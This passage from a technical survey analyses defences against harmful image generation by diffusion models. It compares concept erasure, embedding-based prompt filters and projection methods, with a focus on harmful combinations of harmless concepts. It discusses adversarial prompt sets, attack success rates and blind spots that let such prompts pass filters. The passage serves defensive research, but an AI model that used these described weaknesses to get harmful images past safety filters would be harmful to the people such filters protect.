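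MDR is a fairer measure here than the conditional rate, CMDR, because combination erasure aims to keep the pair from appearing, and CMDR does not count this as a success. COGFD looks worse on CMDR, which rises only from 6.22% to 11.78%. Of the 14.8-point rise in MDR, 11.6 points come from prompts for which the model no longer drew both concepts, and the other 3.2 from pictures with both concepts but no harmful meaning. COGFD had not simply made the model worse at drawing, since the rates for safe pairs and single concepts both stayed within half a point of the original. But the safe pairs are ones that are harmless when combined, so the test does not cover a harmful pair in a harmless scene, such as the family dinner.

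The last column seems to contradict this. COGFD's success rate fell by 14 points on prompts unrelated to the target pair, more than it fell on the target pairs. If that figure were right, COGFD would have damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated prompts more than its ability to draw the combination it was supposed to remove.

There are good reasons to doubt the comparison with the unedited model. The rate on unrelated prompts fell by at least 10 points with all nine defences, including the standing instruction, which doesn't change the model's weights. It fell by 14 points with PromptSlider, which hardly changed any of the other rates. In the first version of the study, which tested four pairs on SDXL, COGFD's rate on unrelated prompts never fell by more than a point. In the later version, COGFD's pictures were closer to the unedited model's than those of any other defence, with an FID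 of 11.52. The researchers may have scored the unedited model on different prompts or with different settings. Some of the fall could be real, but it is safer to compare the defences with each other, and COGFD has the second-best score among them.

The study concludes that erasure faces a severe trade-off between safety and usefulness. That reasonably describes KSCU and RECE, but COGFD's weakness in this test was erasing too little.

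COGFD may have done so much better on Stable Diffusion 1.5 than on SDXL because of its default settings. TwoHamsters notes that most of these methods were optimised for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the paper's first version says that the study used default settings throughout. Defaults could matter a great deal for COGFD because its loss depends on the absolute size of D. SDXL normally generates images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so its latent has four times as many cells as the older model's. If the software adds up the differences without dividing by the number of cells, the same relative change gives a larger D on SDXL. With α at 0.1, the parts would then reach their limit of 0.105 sooner, and training would stop making progress on the combination. This would explain why the parts survived so well, but nobody has tested it.

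Settings are probably only part of the explanation. In the first version of the study, COGFD raised the MDR of one pair, based on a racial stereotype, from 0.41% to 74.18%. The other three pairs gained less than 10 points each with the same model and defaults. The graph's phrases may have matched the prompts for the first pair unusually well. TwoHamsters prompts are full scene descriptions, whereas the published examples from HarmfulCmb are mostly short phrases, so graph coverage probably matters more in the later test. A useful experiment would tune α and the amount of training on SDXL and report results for each pair separately.

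The first version also proposes that future methods make one concept independent of the other, so that P(A | B) ≈ P(A), instead of making a concept rare. Taken literally, this would not prevent the harmful picture. If a prompt asks for two concepts and the model draws each independently with a probability of 0.9, both appear in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pictures. To erase the combination, a method has to make each concept much less likely when the other is drawn.

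### Graphs that edit the prompt

COGFD must be trained again for every theme, whereas *GrOCE* (Han, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph without any training. It finds words related to an unwanted concept and deletes them from the prompt before the generator receives it.

The nodes of this graph are the tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary. A link joins two tokens if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold, which is higher where similarities vary more. Starting from the target, such as "bear", the software collects all tokens within two links and spreads a score outwards from the target:

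s = exp(−φL) · Y

Y is 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, L is a matrix that describes the links, and φ sets how far the score spreads, much as heat spreads through metal. The target and the tokens with the eight highest scores form a cluster, which for "bear" includes "grizzly" and "panda". Each token i in the prompt then receives an influence score:

influence of i = ‖ Σ(j in cluster) exp(−γ · d(i, j)) · ⟨fᵢ, xⱼ⟩ · xⱼ ‖

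Here fᵢ is the token's embedding, xⱼ is the embedding of a concept in the cluster, ⟨fᵢ, xⱼ⟩ measures how similar the two embeddings are, and d(i, j) is the number of links between the token and the concept. The factor γ reduces the influence of distant concepts. The software deletes every token whose influence exceeds a fixed threshold.

Han and colleagues report that preparing to erase ten concepts takes 1.73 seconds, compared with 389 seconds for MACE, a method that changes the weights. When they erased the cartoon character Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.63 to 16.92, and the FID for three other characters was 0. They attribute this perfect FID to precise cuts in the graph, but a simpler explanation is that a prompt for Pikachu contains no token from Snoopy's cluster, so it reaches the generator unchanged and produces the same picture from the same noise. The score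 is therefore little evidence of how the method handles prompts that mention both the target and something else worth keeping.

The tests cover characters, painting styles and broad single concepts such as violence, but no harmful pairs. Under the formula, the software keeps or deletes each token separately, regardless of which others it will keep, although the paper claims that the graph captures dependencies among several concepts. If the target were "underage drinking", the software might delete "wine" from the harmful prompt, but it would probably also delete "wine" from a prompt for an adult dinner. The later conference abstract, *Graph-Guided Online Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), describes the last step as removing links rather than tokens. Even removing links would not erase the combination, because the links represent similarity, and "child" and "wine"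 are not similar.

A developer could adapt the method by building one cluster for children and another for alcohol, then deleting the alcohol cluster only when a prompt contains both concepts. This would cover many more phrases than a blocklist of word pairs, but it would still remove the alcohol from a family dinner where only the adults are drinking.

Newer work uses graphs to find a single target hidden in a longer prompt. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026) call this compositional erasure in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, although no combination in their tests is harmful. Their method, HGSS, looks up words in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. If the target is "mammal", HGSS recognises "poodle" and subtracts its meaning from the prompt's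 embeddings. A separate rule prevents it from treating a baseball bat as an animal. On SEE, Saha and colleagues' test set, members of an erased category still appeared at a rate of 10.02% with HGSS, compared with 29.54% for the method it builds on.

HGSS could help COGFD find other words for "child" and "wine", which a dictionary can supply. But WordNet has no entry for what a child and a glass of wine mean together.

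### Can a graph list meanings that change?

COGFD builds its graph from a harm that somebody has already named. The instructions to the Generator contain both a combination and its theme, and the three kinds of link connect these to related phrases. No link connects one theme to another, so a graph about underage drinking will not help anyone discover that some other pair of ordinary objects has become an insult.

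A new drink is fairly easy to handle because it only adds a name to an existing theme. A language model trained on text about the drink can assign it to that theme, though somebody still has to run the model again.

A new meme is much harder to handle. A pair of ordinary objects can acquire a hateful meaning within days, while the words for them, their dictionary relations and their embeddings in a fixed text encoder stay the same. GrOCE, which Han and colleagues present as a way to remove newly emerging concepts, can insert a new target into its graph immediately, but the links around that target come from similarities the encoder learned before the meme existed. Somebody must also notice the meme first, because the user has to supply the target.

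A language model with access to current news could search for such changes and suggest new starting combinations. This would shorten the delay, but no graph can list a meaning before people start using it. The search would also need to cover many languages and communities, including small ones whose jokes rarely reach the news.

Speed therefore matters as well as coverage, and it depends largely on whether the defence acts on the prompt or changes the model. A provider can take seconds to update a list used for editing prompts, and can delete an entry when a meme fades or a combination turns out to be harmless in most countries. Dai and colleagues count COGFD among the methods that need new training and a changed model file for each target. A provider that runs its own model can replace the file, but people who have already downloaded an earlier version can keep using it.

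## Classifying a prompt by its embedding

A provider can also leave the generator unchanged and check the prompt's embedding before generating an image. The check adds little computation because the text encoder has to compute the embedding anyway. It can also catch synonyms that a blocklist misses. CLIP's training captions describe similar pictures in many ways, so phrases with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

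### Latent Guard: a list of concepts in embedding space

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, kept a list of harmful concepts but compared its entries with the prompt's embedding. They had a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, write harmful concepts and short prompts that contain each concept word for word. The model then rewrote every prompt to remove the harm, so "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". The full set, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. The researchers used 578 of the concepts for training, with 32,528 unsafe prompts and the same number of cleaned ones, and kept the other 145 concepts for testing.

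Latent Guard adds a small trainable layer to a frozen CLIP text encoder. The layer takes a concept from the list and a prompt, and combines them with the attention formula that the image generator uses to link words to picture locations. The concept supplies the queries, and the prompt supplies the keys and values. For the concept "murder", the word "murdered" in a prompt should get a large weight and "man" a small one. The layer produces one embedding for the concept, h(c), and one for the prompt in relation to that concept.

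Training pulls h(c) towards the embedding h(u) of an unsafe prompt that contains the concept, and away from the embeddings h(n) of other prompts. With one matching prompt per concept, the contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(sim(h(c), h(u))/τ) / (exp(sim(h(c), h(u))/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h(c), h(n))/τ)) ]

where sim is a similarity score and τ controls how sharply the loss separates close cases. The sum covers the cleaned version of the prompt and all the other prompts in the batch, both safe and unsafe. The cleaned version matters most because it shares most of its words with the unsafe prompt, so the layer has to find the words that make the difference.

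A provider then compares each new prompt with every entry on its list and blocks the prompt if any similarity is above a threshold. The provider can add entries without further training. The table gives the share of prompts that each method classified correctly when tested on concepts that did not appear in training. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | Exact word | Synonym | Adversarial text |
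|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Similarity of unmodified CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list performed best when the prompt contained the exact word but was useless against synonyms, where Latent Guard lost only about four points. Unmodified CLIP embeddings did poorly even on exact words, so Latent Guard's advantage comes from its training as well as from the embedding. An optimiser produced the adversarial text in the last column by adjusting strings until their embeddings matched those of harmful prompts. These strings evade a word list, but they only work if they keep the harmful embedding, which Latent Guard checks.

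The paper does not give a false alarm rate, but its accuracy figures put an upper limit on it. Half the test prompts are harmful and half are harmless, so an accuracy of 86.7% means that the miss rate and the false alarm rate add up to 26.6%. A service could not accept a false alarm rate close to 26.6%. The harmless prompts may also be unusually easy to classify, because the researchers told the language model to turn each unsafe prompt into a very positive statement. A filter could do well on this test partly by recognising a cheerful tone.

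Results were weaker on prompts from other sources. Accuracy was 79.4% on an older set, Unsafe Diffusion, and 70.1% on I2P mixed with ordinary captions, even though the researchers tuned the threshold separately for each. When they removed half the entries from the list, accuracy fell to 60.0% and 62.9%. An ordinary safe-or-unsafe classifier with a similar design and no list scored 73.7% and 65.4%. Comparing prompts with a list therefore works better than ordinary classification only if the list is fairly complete.

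### Could "underage drinking" be an entry?

Latent Guard's training mainly teaches it to find one named concept in a sentence. In every training pair, the unsafe prompt contains the harmful word and the cleaned prompt does not, so the layer never has to recognise harm in a prompt where every word is acceptable. However, its list of blocked concepts could include the harmful theme instead of its parts.

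The software would accept such an entry, because a concept can have several tokens and the published list already includes "physical abuse". The proof about additive scores does not rule out the idea either, because it does not cover embeddings of whole prompts. A list of themes would also be much shorter than a list of pairs, and even long lists are quick to check. Liu and colleagues compared a prompt with 578 entries in about 1 millisecond, and with 3,000 in at most about 35 milliseconds.

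Some indirect evidence supports this. Latent Guard was right 82.4% of the time on synonyms of concepts that were absent from training, so it can connect an entry with wording it was not trained on. In another test, the closest entry to an unsafe prompt was the correct one in about 93% of cases, so the layer usually identifies the particular concept, not just general danger.

But "a child with a glass of wine" describes a scene from which a person infers underage drinking, rather than naming it with a synonym, and the training prompts did not teach Latent Guard to make such inferences. The filter might also match "underage" to "child" and "drinking" to "wine" separately, in which case it would block a prompt for a family dinner where only the adults have wine. The published list also includes the entry "alcoholic", so the filter might block a prompt about underage drinking because of the alcohol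 alone, and a correct block would not show that it had recognised the combination.

Liu and colleagues did not test an entry of this kind. Neither did the TwoHamsters study, because its eight filters do not include Latent Guard or the other two methods in this section. A researcher could run a simple experiment by adding "underage drinking" to the list and comparing the scores for a child with wine, a child alone, wine alone and the family dinner, of which only the first should exceed the threshold.

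If the entry failed, new training pairs might help. In each pair, the unsafe prompt could describe the scene without naming the theme, and the cleaned prompt could keep the child and the wine but give the wine to an adult. A language model could write these pairs as easily as the existing ones, and the original training took about 30 minutes on a single graphics card.

### SafeGuider: a classifier on the end marker

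In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to classify the embedding of the end marker, CLIP's summary of the prompt. This method uses no list. They measured attention and found that, in every prompt they tested, the end marker draws on the other tokens more than any other token does. This is largely because CLIP's design places the marker last.

The dataset contained 9,275 ordinary captions, 8,585 harmful prompts with indirect wording and 2,000 harmful prompts with injected strings of symbols. The researchers used about 80% of it for training. The three-layer network takes the 768 numbers of the end marker's embedding and produces a safety score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or less flags the prompt.

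When a prompt is flagged, the software searches for a safer embedding. It deletes each token in turn and measures how much the safety score rises. It then tries deleting several tokens together, keeping the six best candidates at each stage. It looks for an embedding with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original, so that the user still gets a related picture. On average, the whole process added about 12 seconds to an image that took 65 seconds to generate. With this defence, a detector found 82% to 93% fewer nude body parts, depending on the test set.

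The next table compares the classification step with other prompt filters. SafeGuider was not trained on I2P or on the ordinary captions, which come from the COCO dataset.

| | Missed, I2P sexual prompts | Missed, other I2P prompts | False alarms, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 91.00% | 97.41% | 1.00% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 82.00% | 85.23% | 0.15% |
| NSFW-T | 25.00% | 47.71% | 35.13% |
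| GuardT2I | 25.46% | 33.68% | 47.66% |
| SafeGuider | 5.48% | 1.40% | 0.15% |

SafeGuider wrongly flagged 0.70% of captions from the same source as its training data. It missed fewer than 3% of the prompts in three other unfamiliar adversarial sets. In one test, an attacker who knew the design tried to disturb the end marker, and the attack's success rate stayed at 0.46%. The classifier also worked with other generators, missing 5.37% of sexual I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 6.44% on FLUX.1, for which the researchers trained a second version for the T5 encoder.

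These figures are impressive, but the harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harm. The harmless ones, in both training and testing, are plain captions of photographs. Many of the harmful ones are image requests, and one published example ends with the names of an illustrator and an art website, so SafeGuider may have learned partly to tell captions from requests. A fairer test of false alarms would use harmless requests from the online gallery that supplied I2P's prompts.

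The results on I2P are another reason for caution. SafeGuider flagged about 95% of the sexual prompts and 99% of the others. Yet when Liu and colleagues generated pictures from I2P with an unprotected model, image detectors classified only 36.5% of them as inappropriate. The detectors miss some harmful pictures, and a prompt can be objectionable even if its picture is harmless. Still, the gap suggests that SafeGuider's score depends on features that harmful prompts share with many prompts that produce harmless pictures.

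SafeGuider can in principle recognise harmful combinations, because it classifies the whole prompt and its network can learn interactions between features. Its harmless training captions include one about bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones", which a filter can pass only by taking the context into account. However, its harmful data cover subjects such as pornography, violence and self-harm, and the tests do not separate harmful combinations of harmless concepts from indirect descriptions of a single harmful thing.

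A direct test would score a prompt with and without each concept. Let u be the log-odds of safety, which is above zero when the safety score is above 0.5. The interaction between "child" and "wine" is

u(child and wine) − u(child) − u(wine) + u(neither)

Suppose that u is 4 for the prompt with neither concept, 3 with only the child and 2 with only the wine. If the two effects add up, u is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 for the full prompt, which passes. If u is −2 instead, the interaction is −3 and the classifier has responded to the combination. SafeGuider's search already computes scores for prompts with a token deleted, so this test would take little extra work. The test would also need harmless scenes with both concepts, because a classifier that flags every child near every glass of wine would show a strong interaction too.

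If the classifier flags the combination, the search suits this kind of harm quite well, because deleting "wine" would make the scene acceptable while keeping the child and the table. But the search can only delete tokens, so it cannot replace the wine with juice.

### Disciplined Diffusion: harmful and harmless neighbours

A prompt for underage drinking may resemble known harmful prompts and also resemble many harmless family scenes. A filter that measures only the first similarity ignores half of this evidence. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disciplined Diffusion*, measure both. (This is a different team from the one behind TwoHamsters.)

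The method starts with the CLIP embedding of the prompt and passes it through a small network that has learned to move harmful prompts closer together and away from harmless ones. It then finds the 11 nearest harmful prompts and the 11 nearest harmless prompts in a stored collection. A second network turns the two sets of similarities into a single safety score:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−q(d_harmful, d_harmless)))

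Here d_harmful and d_harmless summarise how close the prompt is to each set of neighbours, and q is the second network. Both networks learn from prompts labelled harmful or harmless.

If the method flags a prompt, the generator still produces the image, but the software blurs parts of it before the user sees it. To choose those parts, the software adds noise to one patch of the image's latent at a time and measures how much the image's similarity to the harmful neighbours falls. It blurs the patches where noise reduces the similarity most. This is meant to avoid a clear refusal, which an attacker could use to locate the filter's boundary.

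The method was tested on four sets of prompts for sexual content. At the default threshold, it flagged 98% of 931 prompts from I2P, 99% of the prompts in each of two adversarial sets and 94% of a large set of explicit prompts. After the blurring step, a safety checker classified between 14% and 20% of the resulting images as harmful, so most of the failures came from prompts that the method had correctly flagged.

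Some of the published figures are inconsistent. In one experiment, blocking every flagged prompt reportedly removed only 74.5% of detected nudity from a set where the method flags 99% of prompts. Blocking that many should remove almost all of it. The formula also flags prompts that score below the threshold, so a higher threshold should flag more prompts, but the reported rates fall as it rises. The researchers may have used a risk score instead, in which case the default threshold of 0.05 would flag every prompt with a risk above 5%, making the false alarm rate especially important.

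The threshold test included only harmful prompts, so it gives no false alarm rate. Ordinary captions provide some indirect evidence. When the researchers blocked flagged prompts outright, the average CLIP score on these captions fell only from 24.56 to 24.38. A blocked caption should score much lower than one that produces a normal picture, so false alarms were probably uncommon. However, these were again plain photo captions, which are a poor substitute for harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

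Using several neighbours helps the method take context into account. The paper describes a harmless prompt whose nearest neighbour was an explicit concept because of a single verb. A filter that used only one neighbour would have flagged the prompt, but using several gave it an acceptable score. Context cleared this prompt, whereas in compositional harm it makes acceptable words harmful.

Whether *Disciplined Diffusion* can do that depends heavily on the stored prompts. If the collection contained only sexual and violent prompts, the nearest neighbours of a prompt for a child with wine would probably be harmless dinners and family portraits. If it also included several scenes of underage drinking, the prompt might be closer to those. A provider could add such scenes quickly, since each needs only one pass through the encoder and the first network. But that network would have learned to measure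 distance without these examples, and tests on sexual content don't show how well it would place them.

### Where harmful combinations lie in CLIP space

All three methods assume that harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in a way that a small network can find in the embedding. TwoHamsters looked for such a difference in pictures, using t-SNE to plot the CLIP embeddings of pictures that show one acceptable concept and of pictures that show the harmful combination. The combinations mostly lay near or between the clusters for their harmless parts and did not form a clearly separate cluster. Pictures of the combinations were also similar to text that names the individual parts, and were not always close to text that names an explicit harm.

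The researchers take this result, together with attention maps that mainly showed individual concepts, as a sign that the models represent each concept but have no distinct signal for the harm in the combination. The result explains why a simple comparison with words such as "violence" would miss many of these pictures, but it is much weaker evidence about prompt classifiers.

One reason is that t-SNE mainly preserves which points are close together. It converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that two points are neighbours, then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their new probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. The resulting plot is a poor guide to the distances between clusters, and it can hide a small but consistent difference among hundreds of dimensions.

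A little algebra shows why such a difference matters. Suppose that a and b are the embeddings of the two parts, and that the combination lies exactly halfway between them, at (a + b)/2. A linear classifier gives this point the average of the scores for a and b. If both parts are below the threshold, the combination must be below it too, and the classifier cannot flag it. Now suppose that the combination is at

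(a + b)/2 + r

where r is a small shift that comes from the harmful meaning. If r points in a similar direction for many harmful pairs, and harmless combinations lack it, a linear classifier can use it to flag the harmful ones. On a t-SNE plot, the points could still appear to lie between their parts.

CLIP embeddings can contain the information needed to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones even when a plot of them doesn't show it. When Liu and colleagues plotted unmodified embeddings of both kinds of prompt, the two groups looked mixed. The groups separated clearly after Latent Guard's trained layer had processed the same embeddings, although for this plot the researchers gave the layer the correct concept for each prompt. When the method had to check the whole list of concepts instead, it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones 98.5% of the time, on familiar concepts with exact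 wording.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Qi and colleagues plotted the end-marker embeddings of captions and harmful prompts and found clear clusters, but differences in writing style could produce the same clusters.

The TwoHamsters plot also shows picture embeddings, whereas prompt filters use text embeddings. A picture's embedding can barely reflect who is drinking the wine even when the prompt specifies it, and the picture can show an arrangement that the prompt never mentions. The prompt filter NSFW-T detected 83% of the harmful combinations in TwoHamsters, which is some evidence that the wording carries useful information.

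Most importantly, the plot compares combinations with their separate parts, but a useful filter has to distinguish a child drinking wine from a family dinner with the same child and wine. To find out whether text embeddings allow this, researchers would need to train a classifier on prompts for both kinds of scene and test it on concept pairs that were absent from its training. Success would suggest that different pairs share a shift like r, which a defence could also try to remove from the embedding by projection.

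## Removing unsafe directions from a prompt embedding

Some defences edit a suspicious prompt's embedding to remove its harmful meaning, without refusing the prompt or retraining the generator. The generator then makes a picture from the edited embedding. A false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would, because the picture may still be close to the request.

### What projection removes

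An unsafe direction is a direction in embedding space along which harmful prompts differ on average from harmless ones. Let w be a vector of length 1 that points this way, and let x be the embedding of a prompt. The product x·w measures how far x extends along w, and projection subtracts that part:

x′ = x − (x·w)w

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers and w = (1, 0), so the first number measures closeness to explicit harm and the second measures everything else. The values in this table are made up for illustration.

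| Prompt | Before | After | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly harmful | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Medical | (0.4, 0.9) | (0, 0.9) | 0.91 |
| Harmful combination | (0.1, 0.99) | (0, 0.99) | 0.99 |

The explicit prompt loses its harmful part. The medical prompt, perhaps for a surgeon at work, loses meaning it needed, because blood and wounds lie in the same direction as violence. The harmful combination hardly changes, because neither of its parts is close to explicit harm. A stronger projection would not help, since the first number is already zero in all three cases. The defender needs a different direction that harmful combinations share and harmless prompts lack.

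### Where a direction comes from

One way to find a direction is to collect prompts that have only the target in common. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, had ChatGPT write varied prompts that all mention a target such as Monet's style. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to get the direction these prompts share most strongly. Because words describe some targets poorly, they also learned an artificial word from a reference picture and used it in the prompts. For a target with several forms, they repeated this with more pictures and removed each direction in turn.

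The SAFER method multiplies the projection into the cross-attention weights, so it is also a form of concept erasure. In tests on ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the erased object in 8.2% of pictures, and in 8.0% when the prompt used a synonym. Its recognition rate for the other nine kinds fell from 98.6% to 91.1%.

The researchers also tested the combination of Picasso's style and a cat. They could remove either one and keep the other, or remove both. They did not try to remove only cats in Picasso's style while keeping other cats and other pictures in that style, and these projections could not do it. Like UCE's edit, a projection is linear, so one that leaves both parts unchanged can change only r, the part of the embedding that the combination adds to them. To prevent pictures of underage drinking while still allowing pictures of children and pictures of wine, a defender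 therefore has to find the direction of r.

### PurifyGen: one token at a time

*PurifyGen* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) checks each token in a prompt separately for harm. It starts with two lists, one of harmful concepts and one of clean concepts such as "purity" and "modesty". The embeddings of the concepts in each list span a subspace, the set of all points that can be reached by adding multiples of those embeddings. For each token, the method measures how much of the embedding lies outside each subspace. It labels the token risky if less lies outside the harmful subspace than outside the clean one.

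Safe tokens stay as they are. A risky token gets a new embedding:

new embedding = part outside the harmful subspace + part inside the clean subspace

The first term removes harmful meaning, and the second strengthens acceptable meaning. (As printed, the formula for the first term keeps the harmful part and discards the rest. This contradicts the description in the text, so it is probably a misprint.)

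Cao and colleagues tested PurifyGen on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five sets of prompts, most of them written to obtain nudity from protected models. On the Ring-A-Bell set, the attack success rate fell from 83.1% to 12.6%. All three parts of the method seem necessary, because leaving out any one of the token test, the removal or the clean subspace raised this rate to between 28.5% and 29.5%. On another set, MMA-Diffusion, more than half the attacks still succeeded. The method also works on video generators, although one of them still produced violence in 48.6% of cases, down from 71.7%.

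The token test relies on the paper's stated assumption that a prompt's objectionable meaning is usually concentrated in a few words. In the paper's example, "a man gets killed", only "killed" is related to murder. In "a child with a glass of wine", no word is objectionable by itself. The prompt reaches the generator unchanged if every token is closer to the clean list than to the harmful list. If a provider adds "wine" to the harmful list, the software will also alter "wine" in prompts about adults having dinner.

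Token-by-token methods may still detect some relations between concepts, because each token's embedding in CLIP contains information from the tokens before it. The embedding of "wine" after "a child drinking" therefore differs somewhat from its embedding after "an adult drinking", and a test on single tokens could detect the difference if it were large enough. But word order determines which token contains this information. In "wine in the hands of a child", the token for "child" contains information about the wine, not the other way round.

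### DTVI: every token, then the picture

Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *DTVI* against editing only a few tokens, because the text encoder spreads harmful meaning across the whole prompt. Their method changes the entire embedding and intervenes again during image generation. It does this for every prompt, without first checking whether the prompt is harmful.

The change to the embedding has three steps:

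1. A linear classifier learns to separate seven categories of harmful prompt from each other, which gives one direction per category. The software subtracts the part of the embedding along each direction and restores the embedding's original size.
2. The software subtracts an average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. These come in matched pairs that differ only in the harmful attribute.
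3. It limits the total change to 10% of the embedding's size.

The directions in the first step distinguish one kind of harm from another, such as violence from hate. They may miss features that all seven categories share, because those features don't help tell the categories apart. The second step therefore has to supply the contrast with harmless prompts.

Tan and colleagues call their method sequence-level, and it does act on the whole sequence, but neither of its two steps compares one token with another, such as "child" with "wine". The first step uses the same directions for every token, and the amount it subtracts from a token depends on that token alone. The second step applies the same shift to every prompt, apart from its scale. The method can therefore respond to a relation only if the encoder has already encoded it in individual tokens, which is also true of PurifyGen.

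During denoising, a similar correction acts on the output h of each cross-attention layer. For each category, a vector v of length 1 gives the average difference between the outputs for harmful and harmless prompts, and the software computes

h′ = h − max(0, β · (h·v)) · v

for each category and adds up the corrections. With β = 2, the published setting, a single correction does more than remove the harmful part. It reverses it, since a value of 0.3 along v becomes −0.3.

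On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DTVI reduced the number of unsafe pictures by 94.43% on average across four sets of prompts for sexual content, and by 88.56% across seven categories of harm. On the seven categories, ESD reduced it by only 5.74% and UCE by 21.26%. The results for single categories are less certain than they look because, judging by the percentages, the unprotected model produced only about 30 unsafe pictures each for harassment, shocking content and illegal activity.

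In a test on three of the sexual-content sets, changing only the embedding reduced unsafe pictures by 54.19%, acting only during denoising reduced them by 77.57%, and doing both reduced them by 92.99%. The embedding stage also damaged ordinary pictures more, with an FID of 19.30 against 12.66 for the denoising stage. Its 10% limit may partly explain why it was weaker. In the two-number example, the explicit prompt could lose only about 0.1 of its 0.6. Loosening the limit improved the defence but changed the pictures for harmless prompts more.

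DTVI acts on every prompt, so it doesn't depend on a detector, which could help with combinations that detectors overlook. But it has little effect on a combination that barely extends along the unsafe directions. It also degrades the images produced from harmless prompts. SafeRedir, which intervenes only when it judges a prompt unsafe, had an FID of 4.43 on ordinary captions, compared with 20.54 for the complete DTVI (lower is better).

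### CALM: many local corrections

Park and colleagues investigated how much harm one fixed set of directions can cover before designing their own defence. They used 30 short terms for each of seven kinds of harm, 210 in all, and studied where the terms lie in the embedding space of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder.

The researchers first checked whether different kinds of harm share directions in this space. On a scale where 1 means identical subspaces, two harmful categories overlapped by 0.028 on average, only slightly more than unrelated harmless categories (0.021) and less than groups of dog breeds (0.076). Directions learned from six harmful categories also covered the seventh poorly, even when the researchers added more directions.

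A second measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ · log pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of the variation that lies along direction j. The effective rank was about 22 for single categories and 187.47 for all seven together. Its maximum is 29 for 30 terms and 209 for 210 terms, and any varied list would come fairly close to that maximum, so high values are unsurprising. The overlap figures are better evidence because they include harmless categories for comparison.

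Removing more directions covers more harmful concepts but also damages nearby harmless ones. When the researchers projected out a larger subspace, terms from medical emergencies, combat sports and historical conflicts lost more of their meaning than general harmless terms did. This is the same effect as in the medical prompt from the two-number example, but measured on real embeddings.

Park and colleagues propose CALM, a three-stage defence that replaces the single set of directions with 210 pairs of terms. Each pair consists of a harmful term and a harmless neighbour, such as "drug dealing" and "pharmacy visit".

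The first is routing. For each pair, the software subtracts the prompt's cosine similarity to the harmless term from its similarity to the harmful one. It combines these margins into a score for each category, giving most weight to the largest, and selects up to three categories with positive scores. If no score is positive, it passes the prompt through unchanged.

The second stage corrects the tokens. Each selected category has a direction q, which points from its harmless terms towards its harmful ones. A boundary across this direction divides the space into a harmful and a safe half, and the software moves a token h only if it is on the harmful side:

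h′ = h − max(0, q·h + m) · q

The margin m is 5% of the token's length. With q = (1, 0), a token at (0.6, 0.8) moves to (−0.05, 0.8), just inside the safe half, while one at (−0.2, 0.9) does not move. The medical prompt at (0.4, 0.9) would still lose its 0.4 component along q if the software had selected the category. The routing should prevent this, because the prompt should be closer to the harmless terms.

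The third stage acts during the first 30% of the denoising steps. For each selected category, the generator predicts the noise for the harmful terms and for the harmless terms, and the difference between the two predictions gives a direction. The software then subtracts the part of the prompt's guidance that points in that direction.

The next table shows the share of attacks that produced nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in the PurifyGen and CALM studies. SAFREE, an earlier method, builds one harmful subspace from a list of keywords and moves nearby tokens away from it.

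| | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PurifyGen study:** no defence | 83.1% | 95.7% | 69.7% |
| UCE | 33.1% | 86.7% | 43.0% |
| SAFREE | 29.5% | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| PurifyGen | 12.6% | 55.3% | 17.4% |
| **CALM study:** no defence | 79.7% | 96.2% | 80.2% |
| UCE | 11.4% | 41.4% | 26.5% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 60.3% | 28.4% |
| CALM | 7.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |

UCE's results differ so much between the studies that small differences between PurifyGen and CALM are not meaningful. But SAFREE's results are similar across the studies, and on MMA-Diffusion CALM improved on SAFREE by far more than PurifyGen did. CALM also barely changed the FID for ordinary captions (24.68, against 24.53 without a defence). It was much less effective on FLUX.1, where it reduced the attack success rate only from 73.4% to 43.0%.

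There is little evidence that routing itself helps. In a small test with 30 prompts at a time, the attack success rate was 6.7% whether up to three categories were selected or all seven, and selecting all seven made the pictures match their prompts only slightly less well. Leaving out the token correction raised the rate to 28.9%, and leaving out the denoising correction raised it to 10.0%. In CALM, unlike in DTVI, most of the protection comes from the change to the embedding.

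### Negative prompts on an erased model

Negative guidance leaves the prompt's embedding alone and makes the correction in the noise prediction. Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), from the study that introduced the I2P prompts, adds a third term to ordinary guidance:

guided noise = ε(z) + λ · [ε(z, c) − ε(z)] − μ · [ε(z, n) − ε(z)]

Everything before μ is ordinary guidance with strength λ. The second bracket is the effect of n, a text that names unwanted content, and μ varies with the prompt and n. As with ESD, naming a whole combination such as "a child drinking wine" also pushes the picture away from the child and the glass.

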